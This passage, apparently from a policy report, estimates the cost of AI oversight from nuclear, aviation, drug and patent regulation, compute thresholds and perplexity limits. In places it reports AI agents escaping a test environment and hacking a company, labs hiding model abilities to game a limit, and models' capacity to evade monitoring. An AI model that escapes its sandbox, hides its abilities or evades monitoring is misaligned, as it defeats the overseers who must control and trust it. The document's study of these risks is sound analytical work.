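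Besides Iraq, Baker lists Iran, Libya and Syria as states that built secret nuclear facilities under the same kind of agreement without the IAEA noticing. The ordinary safeguards did much better at what they were designed for. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these agreements, and in North Korea the first inspections revealed that the government had processed more plutonium than it claimed.

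The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension to a state's safeguards agreement, adopted on 15 May 1997 (Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, *Additional Protocol Adopted*). A state that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some conditions, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. By September 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force.

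The protocol also lets the IAEA follow up on tips. National intelligence services could always tell the agency about a suspicious building, but under the older agreements it had very limited means to investigate. Under the protocol, it took samples at three suspected sites in Iran, at least some of which it had learned about from other governments. According to Baker, all three sites contained processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

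This is good but thin evidence for the value of legal authority. Baker calls the protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work, because Iran is almost the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while under one. Even with the wider powers, the IAEA reaches conclusions slowly. In 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

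The IAEA's spending also understates what detection costs. Its verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, but Baker finds that tips from intelligence agencies appear irreplaceable for finding secret sites. Those agencies pay for the satellites and spies, and the IAEA gets the results free. An AI regulator with the same legal powers but no comparable source of tips would have to spend more or find less. Whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, could fill part of the gap.

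The 737 MAX is a counterexample to the idea that authority is enough. The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the aircraft, but Hadfield and Clark describe its oversight as "grossly underfunded and inadequate" and say government inspectors had repeatedly reported this before the crashes.

Iran has shown since 2025 that a legal right of access may not get inspectors into a facility. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined the attacks. The IAEA stopped its verification work, and by the end of the month its director general, Rafael Grossi, had withdrawn all inspectors because of the danger. On 2 July, Iran's president approved a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi (2025), in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, answered that a national law can't create obligations for the IAEA,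 and that Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force.

Access partly recovered that autumn. After an agreement signed in Cairo in September, Iran let inspectors into almost all the facilities that the attacks had not affected, the IAEA (2025) said that November. Inspectors still could not enter any of the bombed ones. A new war began in February 2026, and all inspections in Iran stopped again. Inspections resumed around the start of June with a visit to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. By then, the IAEA (2026) had lost track of the nuclear material at the bombed sites, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

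Inspectors should normally check such material every month, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). They had not seen it for 17 months when the IAEA's board met in November 2026. There is also an enrichment plant at Isfahan that they have never visited and whose exact location the agency doesn't know.

The IAEA lacks access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites, not money or staff. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, quotes four Western governments as saying that inspectors "have been ready to return for a long time now" and that no technical reason prevents it. Bushehr was the only place they had inspected in the previous quarter. The agency still has its legal rights. In October, Grossi told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation"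 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

The IAEA lacks a penalty large enough to deter states from refusing access. Iran is refusing openly, so p is 1, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalty F. The agency can cut off its assistance or suspend a state's membership privileges, but Baker doubts that either would deter a government that wants nuclear weapons. Anything stronger is up to other states. Military force hasn't restored access either. The IAEA pulled out its inspectors because of the strikes, and Iran now cites the threat of further attacks as its reason for not discussing their return.

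A national AI regulator is in a much better position than the IAEA. A lab can't pass a law to suspend cooperation, and a court can order it to admit inspectors. The lab can still lobby the government or threaten to move abroad, but it can't resist with military force. Iran is therefore more comparable to the situation an international AI agency would face, because its inspectors would need the consent of governments.

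In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage likes the idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He thinks computing supply chains would be easier to monitor than nuclear ones, because so few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. But he points out that the IAEA had considerable access in Iran and hardly anyone doubted its main findings, yet this didn't prevent the war. He also expects some facts about AI to be hard to verify even with access. For example, inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres without knowing whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its research.

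Some kinds of oversight need neither legal authority nor anyone's consent. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses whether 24 of the IAEA's tools could work for AI. A confidential inventory of all the chips and other hardware in a data centre gets a low rating for feasibility, because it would need a central body that could compel companies to report. Wider voluntary reporting gets a medium rating, since it depends on the companies' goodwill. A shared database of public information, such as research papers, patents and shipping records, gets a high rating, because independent researchers could build it without permission from a government or a lab. The database would lack whatever the labs had kept secret, however.

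## Whether rulemaking and standard-setting cost more as an industry grows

A small public body has its best chance of keeping up with a rich industry in rulemaking, because a rule takes about as much work to write for fifty firms as for five. If drafting and consultation cost £3 million, the cost per firm is £600,000 with five firms and £60,000 with fifty. Other governments can also copy a finished rule at very little cost. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

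The number of firms is therefore not the cost driver. The yearly cost depends mostly on how often a government has to revise its rules, r, and how much each revision costs, k:

C = F + r·k

A rule that costs £3 million to write and lasts ten years costs an average of £300,000 a year. If the government has to rewrite it every year, it costs £3 million a year. Growth in industry spending raises the annual cost only if it changes the technology faster, so that rules need revising more often, or makes firms fight harder over each revision, so that each one costs more.

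### Frequent revisions and hard-fought ones

California has had to revisit its AI rules quickly. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) records that SB 53 took effect in 2026. The order started a revision in September of that year, and the recommendations came out on 18 November.

SB 53 mostly relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices. Under the new recommendations described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

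One reason for the hurry was a gap in the law. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

Earlier opposition may partly explain the gap. State senator Scott Wiener first wrote a broader bill, SB 1047. Eight of California's members of Congress intervened over it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then later signed the narrower SB 53. Wiener now calls that choice a mistake. If he is right, the fight over the first bill made a second round of lawmaking necessary, so a higher k also led to a higher r.

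The review seems to have needed few resources. Two state agencies, advised by four outside experts, finished it in less than three months. Turning the recommendations into standards will be much more work, because the state would have to write the detail that SB 53 left to the labs.

Firms have more reason to contest a rule as they grow. A rule that added 1% to Anthropic's costs would cost it about $700 million a year at its third-quarter 2026 rate of spending, and twice that if its spending doubled. Even at the 2026 rate, the company could rationally spend tens of millions of dollars opposing such a rule with only a modest chance of success.

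This opposition also creates work for the regulator, because US agencies have to respond to significant public comments on a proposed rule. If each comment takes half an hour of staff time, 100 comments take 50 hours and 10,000 take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work. Most agencies can manage that, but the technical comments that a well-funded firm commissions can take far longer than half an hour each.

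In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) measured who contests rules. They studied 90 rulemakings in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits on toxic air pollution from over 100 major industries. They looked at each rulemaking before the agency published its proposal, during the public comment period and after the final rule.

Industry took part far more than anyone else. Before a proposal came out, industry groups averaged dozens of contacts with the EPA per rule, while public-interest groups averaged fewer than one. Industry filed about 80% of the public comments, and public-interest groups less than 5%. Public-interest groups filed no comments on roughly half the rules.

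These counts measure participation, not influence. A factory owner may write to the EPA to correct a mistake about how a furnace works, and the correction may improve the rule. But officials who hear almost entirely from one side will tend to learn about the mistakes that cost that side money. Contacts before the proposal probably matter most, because the agency has already chosen its basic approach by the time the public sees a draft.

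The courts did little to offset the imbalance because they reviewed only 8% of the 90 rules, so most of the contest took place inside the agency.

A bigger budget would help the EPA check what industry tells it, but it wouldn't produce the comments that industry's opponents couldn't afford to write. A government could fund outside groups to write them. Ten technical specialists at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, much less than a single disputed rule can cost an industry.

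### World standards on small budgets

An international standard-setter's central office needs few resources when other people do most of the drafting. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, had a regular budget of a little over C$100 million a year in the early 2020s, or about US$80 million. That is about 0.008% of airlines' yearly revenue, which is close to $1 trillion.

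The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has had a budget of roughly £40 million a year. It sets safety and pollution rules for a world fleet of more than 100,000 ships, which carry over four fifths of traded goods by volume. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the UN's food and health agencies, has had a core budget of around $5 million a year, while international trade in food is worth nearly $2 trillion.

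These bodies leave nearly all enforcement to their member states, so their budgets cover only part of what the whole system costs. The US Federal Aviation Administration alone spends more than $20 billion a year, although most of that pays for air traffic control.

Members also supply most of the labour. Governments and industry associations nominate the specialists on ICAO's expert panels. At the IMO, national delegations submit proposals and negotiate the text. Each Codex committee, such as those on food hygiene and additives, has a host government that pays for its meetings. If 300 experts each gave a tenth of their time to a standards body, they would do the work of 30 full-time staff. At $200,000 a year per full-time employee, that work would be worth $6 million a year, more than Codex's core budget.

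Employers that lend experts gain influence over the standard, and they usually have an interest in it. Some IMO delegations have included people from shipping companies or from private firms that run a country's ship registry. A government that can't spare an expert has little say in the drafts, even if it has a vote at the end. Capture is therefore a problem even where an organisation's own staff are entirely independent.

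An industry's growth can bring in more money for its standards body, even if it barely raises that body's costs. Curl (2024) explains in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that the IMO sets members' dues partly by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, so more shipping means more dues to collect. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental federation of national standards bodies, received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on sales of standards. Selling standards saves public money, but companies, and anyone who wants to check their compliance, may have to pay to read them.

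Relying on volunteer experts works less well when the work is continuous. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research but doesn't set standards, has an annual budget of about $10 million and relies on volunteer scientists. It publishes its main reports every five to seven years. Even at that pace, climate experts have called the model "intense, stressful, and unsustainable". Curl expects that an AI equivalent would need to report more often and would therefore have to pay its experts.

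The same would presumably apply to AI standards. An employer may happily lend an engineer for two weeks a year to update a standard for aircraft tyres, but an AI lab is much less likely to lend a leading researcher for three months a year, especially if a rival lab could earn millions from that researcher's time. A standards body that wants independent people to keep its standards current would have to offer salaries, so its costs would rise with pay in the industry.

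### Europe's code and its missing standards

The European Commission relied on outside experts to draft its code of practice on general-purpose AI models. Its AI Office organised the process, but thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and the chairs published three drafts over the next six months. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, a little over two months late and about three weeks before the legal duties it explains took effect.

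That is fast for a document covering transparency, copyright and the safety of the most capable models. It also required far fewer public employees than if officials had written every draft themselves.

The labs could influence the code by attending separate workshops with the chairs and by refusing to sign it, since it is voluntary. Meta did refuse, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Even chairs who understood the technology well therefore had some reason to avoid a text that most labs would reject. Doubling the AI Office's staff would not have changed this, but a credible plan to enforce the law strictly against companies that didn't sign would have made refusal less attractive.

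Europe's technical standards for "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, have taken much longer. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write them. These are two private associations of national standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of experts from companies, universities and other organisations. The committees missed the April 2025 deadline. In October 2025, the two associations adopted emergency measures to speed up the work, including small drafting groups and the option of skipping a final vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

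The law's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Because the standards were late, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the duties until as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery. Companies had complained that they couldn't prepare to meet standards that didn't exist.

Paying experts to work on the drafts full time could have removed part of this delay, but it would have done less to reduce the delay caused by the need for agreement. A consensus process gives every participant some power to slow it down, and a firm that gains from a later deadline has no reason to hurry. The emergency measures mostly changed procedures, which suggests that CEN and CENELEC saw procedure as a large part of the problem.

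### Paying now or paying later

A government can save money on writing a rule and then spend more on enforcing it. The broad principles that Schuett and colleagues favour cost more to enforce than specific rules, but go out of date more slowly.

Suppose that any revision costs £2 million. A specific rule needs one every year and costs £100,000 per firm per year to enforce. A principle needs one every five years, or £400,000 a year, but costs £500,000 per firm to enforce. In millions of pounds a year, the totals for n firms are:

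specific rule: 2 + 0.1n

principle: 0.4 + 0.5n

The principle and the specific rule cost the same with four firms. With three, the principle is cheaper (£1.9 million against £2.3 million), and with twenty, the specific rule is cheaper (£4 million against £10.4 million). An industry with a handful of frontier labs is near the point where the choice makes little difference to the budget. If the same regime covered hundreds of firms, principles would become expensive.

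Schuett and colleagues favor adding specific rules over time, but warn that these can encourage labs to tick boxes. They also think the right level of detail varies between requirements. For instance, a duty to report a stolen model could be specific long before anyone knows how to specify a safe training process.

### Compute thresholds

One of the most specific rules in AI law is the compute threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 training operations. SB 53's is 10^26.

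Checking these thresholds takes little work. A regulator can multiply the number of chips by their useful speed and the length of the training run. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips take about 96 days to reach 10^26 operations. The regulator can roughly check the result against the lab's rental bills and electricity use. The work doesn't grow with the number of chips, since the calculation is the same for 300,000.

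A compute threshold works as long as compute is a good guide to what a model can do, and it has become a less reliable one. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in December 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). He attributes it to rapid progress in algorithms. backslashN points out in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training.

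Most of the 2026 Claude models therefore fall below California's threshold, though the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute, according to a reply in the same discussion. If even one model exceeds the threshold, SB 53 still applies to Anthropic, because the law also places duties on the developer. But a company that kept every model below 10^26 could have a frontier system and no duties under the law.

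This is a cost problem as well as a legal one. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A threshold meant to catch that ability would have to fall about ninefold in two years. Each cut would require another contested revision and bring in weaker models from less efficient developers, which the regulator would then have to review. The frequency of revision, r, would therefore rise, even though the check itself stays cheap.

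backslashN sees a wider danger for international agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. If a dangerous model needs only a modest amount of compute, someone could train it in a cluster that nobody watches.

### Limits on capability

Leaders at OpenAI have suggested more directly regulating what models can do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on such limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They favour measuring capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, as OpenAI's chief scientist proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

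Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, a model assigns a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −log p, and its perplexity is the exponential of the loss (with natural logarithms). A model that always assigns the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor that labs agree not to go below.

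Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants labs to commit to a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage and says that comparing labs is difficult because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token.

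Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. One splits the passage into 130 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.80. The other splits it into 160, so its loss per token is 0.65, and it appears to have broken a limit that sets a minimum of 0.70. A regulator could fix this by dividing by the number of letters instead and testing every model on the same text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could create a shared test set fairly easily.

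Kaplan's objections are harder to fix. In his response to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from feedback to write code or solve problems. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

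| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences mean little, but the settings can't easily explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3.

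Loss can also fall faster without a matching change in capability. According to Radar Digital, the independent evaluator METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without an equivalent acceleration in measures of capability. A limit on loss might therefore stop some models too early and others too late.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and because −log 0 is infinite, its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, yet it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to distinguish from ordinary design choices.

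Auditors would therefore have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities that the lab had hidden. Without competent auditors, the limit would depend on the labs' good faith. Enforcing it would take some of the scarcest expertise in the field, even though the rule seems to need only one number from each lab. That expertise would be needed for only a few models at a time.

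The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Kaplan works for one of the companies that any limit would bind, and Pachocki for another. Hardly anyone else has the data to join the argument, because labs rarely publish their loss figures. As with borrowed experts at the IMO, the people who know enough to write the rule have a stake in it. Larsen and colleagues, who work outside the labs, accept much of the criticism but would still welcome the limit as a start. They think slowing AI progress is urgent and that labs could amend the standard later. They worry more that labs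 would keep improving their algorithms under the limit, which would allow a sudden jump if it is relaxed or a company breaks it.

Besides pretraining loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but each is much more expensive to check. Capability tests have to change as models outgrow them, and measuring how much AI speeds up research means examining how a lab's staff work. Kaplan suggests placing independent auditors inside the labs to verify the results.

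A related proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is much simpler to write. For a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier, a lab would not use it for AI research. An official could draft that rule in an afternoon, but checking compliance would require access to the lab's internal records for each of those days.

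## Whether a reviewer can check a submission for much less than it cost to make

A reviewer can often check the claims in a submission for a tiny fraction of what the submission cost to produce. The reviewer also has to find what was left out, which can take far more effort because a submission can mislead even when every sentence in it is true.

### A proof that computers checked in minutes

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities,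 2026).

A Lean proof reduces to a very long list of tiny steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A program checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The amount of computation this takes depends on the proof's length and what each step computes, not on how hard the proof was to find.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one checker took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 processor threads and another took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64. That is about 37 and 3.5 thread-hours, respectively. At five cents per thread-hour, the slower check cost less than two dollars, not including the cost of compiling the proof's 175,187 modules.

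Nobody outside Anthropic can work out the ratio of the cost of checking to the cost of making, because Alpöge hadn't disclosed how much computing he used. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) pointed this out on the day of the release. But a week of a mathematician's salary alone would be around a thousand times the cost of the slower check.

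Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had found the proof. This would be a serious conflict of interest in most kinds of review, but it hardly matters here because anyone can download the files and repeat the checks. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the code themselves and that third parties contributed their own checkers.

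People still had to check that the proof was of the right statement. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this problem "specification risk", because Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement but not that the statement is the one its author meant. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is very easy to write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it doesn't state the Riemann hypothesis. In Alpöge's case, experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, which fits on one line.

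Nobody had to understand the proof to check it, either. Landymore (2026) describes it in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* as almost unreadable and equivalent to about 60,000 pages. This bothers mathematicians a lot, but a regulator who only wanted to know whether a claim was true could accept it.

Safety claims rarely take this form, because hardly anyone can state them precisely enough. Whether a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon depends on what the terrorist already knows, what materials they can get and how they phrase their questions, and no one has a short definition of that in Lean. In addition, the evidence comes from experiments, which cover only some of the situations in which a model will be used.

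Computer scientists have proved safety properties of smaller and better-defined systems. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. The proof took around 20 person-years and assumes the hardware works properly. A frontier model has billions of numerical parameters and no comparably precise specification.

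### What a submission leaves out

Leaving out a test can make a safety argument more convincing, whereas Lean rejects a proof with a missing step. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. A company that runs 20 such trials has about a 40% chance of passing at least one. If it submits only a trial that passed, a reviewer can recheck every calculation and find no mistake.

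Turner and colleagues (2008) measured this kind of omission in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*. They compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records of 74 studies. In the journal articles, 94% of the published trials had positive results, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Most of the others were either unpublished or published in a way that made them look successful.

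The FDA knew about the failures because the law requires companies to register trials with it in advance if they want to use the results to win approval. It could find omissions by comparing the list of trials with the list of results, which is clerical work and costs much less than running its own trials or searching the companies' offices.

A similar duty might work for AI. A lab can test a model for a dangerous ability many times, with different prompts and settings, and report only the runs that look best. If it had to log each test before running it, a reviewer could ask about missing results. But the log would omit any test that nobody at the lab thought of, or that somebody preferred not to run. The reviewer would have to notice those gaps without help, which takes about as much expertise as the lab has, but not as large a budget.

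### Medicines and reactors

Most real submissions mix the two jobs. Reviewing them costs far more than a Lean check, but much less than producing them. The fee for reviewing a new drug with clinical data is $4,600,753 for fiscal year 2027, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020), in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine to Market*, put the median cost of developing a drug at $985 million, including failed attempts and the cost of capital. The fee is about 0.5% of that.

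The fee understates the cost of the review, though. Application fees provide 20% of the programme's fee revenue and yearly programme fees provide the rest, according to a Federal Register notice for 2026. Total fee revenue is therefore about five times the application fees, or $23 million per full-price application, which is 2.3% of the median development cost. Taxpayers add more money, but the same budget also pays for other work, such as advising companies while they plan their trials, so a few percent of the development cost is a reasonable estimate. The $23 million would be less than 1% of the $2.6 billion that DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated for development in 2016.

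Extra money has made drug reviews faster. In 1992, when Congress introduced user fees, the FDA took an average of more than 29 months to review an application, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The median approval now takes 12 months, or 8 for priority drugs. The Chamber is a business lobby, and its comparison of an average with a median exaggerates the improvement, but that can't account for most of a fall this large.

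The ratio is higher for a new kind of nuclear reactor. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, reported spending more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on its first application for design approval. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges by the hour, and its fees came to roughly $70 million, or 14% of what NuScale spent. At the NRC's rate at the time, about $270 an hour, those fees paid for about 260,000 hours of review, or roughly one hour for every eight hours of the company's work.

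Novelty seems to explain much of the difference. The NRC had never certified a small modular reactor, so its staff had to decide which existing rules made sense for one. They took 41 months from accepting NuScale's application to finishing the safety evaluation. NuScale's next application, for a more powerful version of the same design, took 22 months.

A reviewer's cost driver is therefore the number of submissions, with novel ones counting for more:

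C = F + a·(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N)

Here N is the number of submissions in a year and each v is the novelty of one submission. If a routine submission has a v of 1 and a first-of-its-kind design has a v of 5, two new designs take as much work to review as ten routine ones. What the firm spent isn't in the formula, and matters only if it makes the submission longer or more novel, or leads the firm to submit more of them.

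Drug development shows that an industry's spending can grow much faster than the number of submissions it makes. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell et al., 2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. After inflation, each drug cost about 80 times as much as in 1950. Applications also became much longer, so each one surely cost more to review, but industry spending would still have been the wrong measure of the resources the FDA needed. The agency sets its fees by comparing its resources with the number of applications it expects, as RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* explains.

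Novelty makes AI models harder to review. A lab may release several models a year, and each can have abilities that the previous one lacked, so reviewers save less by relying on earlier reviews than the NRC did with NuScale's second design.

### Patent examiners with less time

A reviewer whose workload grows faster than its staff has to spend less time on each submission. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) studied this effect in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* They used data on about 1.4 million applications to the US patent office, where an examiner spends an average of only 19 hours reading each application, searching for earlier inventions and writing a decision.

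The office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the ranks. When it allots a mid-grade examiner 20 hours for an application, it allots a junior examiner about 29 and a senior one about 15. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through successive promotions, comparing each with their own earlier record, and controlled separately for years of experience.

After a promotion, examiners searched less thoroughly, made fewer of the most time-consuming objections, and granted more patents. The additional patents were weaker than average, which suggests that examiners were not granting more simply because they had learned to recognise a good invention.

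An overworked patent examiner approves more because the law entitles the applicant to a patent unless the examiner finds a reason to refuse. Where the firm carries the burden of proof, a shortage of time should cause delays instead. Delays are safer for the public, but they give the industry a strong reason to ask for a deadline for reviews or for permission to do some of the checking itself.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

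US aviation has relied on delegation since the 1920s, according to *FAA Aviation Certification* (Elwell, 2019). Elwell, the deputy head of the FAA, told Congress that the agency chose the safety standards for a new aircraft and made the final decision, but delegated about 94% of the analysis and testing in between. He described the delegated work as "lower risk and routine". At the time, 79 organisations had permission to do such work.

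In March 2019, Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a Senate subcommittee that ending delegation and doing all this work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. The FAA was defending delegation at the time and had no reason to make the estimate low. Even so, $1.8 billion is less than 2% of Boeing's 2018 revenue, and it would have covered every other American manufacturer too. A government could afford that, but finding 10,000 people who understood aircraft design would have been much harder, because most such people already worked for the manufacturers.

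Elwell put the FAA's own work on the 737 MAX at 110,000 hours over five years, or about 13 full-time employees. At the $180,000 per employee per year implied by his earlier estimate, that work cost about $12 million. Outside estimates of Boeing's development spending on the aircraft start at about $2 billion, so the FAA's work cost well under 1% of that.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A faulty reading from a single sensor could activate it, and this happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

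The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, to examine the certification. The team reported in October 2019. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while around 1,500 Boeing employees did delegated work, or more than 60 for each FAA engineer. The experts doubted that the office had enough staff. They had also heard of undue pressure on some Boeing employees who carried out checks for the FAA.

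Their other main finding was that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of what MCAS did, so it couldn't judge independently whether Boeing's tests were adequate. Boeing had given the agency its material on MCAS in fragments, to groups that had little contact with each other, and never assessed the system as a whole in its certification documents. The experts believed that if the FAA's technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a special review, because Boeing was using the tail in a way it never had before. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

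More engineers might have pieced the fragments together, but checking Boeing's documents more carefully would not have revealed what those documents left out. The FAA needed someone with the time and authority to ask how the whole system worked. That might have taken a few dozen more people, far fewer than 10,000.

Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. It gave the FAA a say in which employees a manufacturer could appoint to do delegated work, banned companies from interfering with those employees, and limited delegation for new safety-critical features until the FAA had checked the assumptions behind them. *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, Administrator, Federal Aviation Administration*, later given to Congress, says the agency also expanded its hiring of inspectors and engineers but gives no numbers.

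The FAA also took back the final check on each finished aircraft before delivery. This is a different task from approving a design, and its cost depends on how many aircraft are built. The agency took over the checks from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). From September 2025, FAA inspectors and Boeing employees did them in alternate weeks. In July 2026, the agency handed the work back to Boeing after what *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) calls an eight-month safety review.

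The alternating weeks worked as a rough experiment. Funk reports that Boeing and the government inspectors issued similar findings, which supports the FAA's decision. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its employees had a strong reason to be careful. They may be less careful in a few years, when nobody else is checking the same aircraft.

Government inspectors hadn't caught everything either. In January 2024, a panel flew off a 737 MAX in mid-air, although the FAA had been doing the final checks on that model for more than four years. Boeing workers had removed the panel during assembly and put it back without its four bolts. The company had no record of the removal, and the interior trim hid the gap. Boeing now builds up to 47 of these jets a month. The FAA's head expects that government inspectors, no longer doing the final checks, will have more time to find defects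 earlier in production, which might have helped with the missing bolts.

### Who pays the auditor

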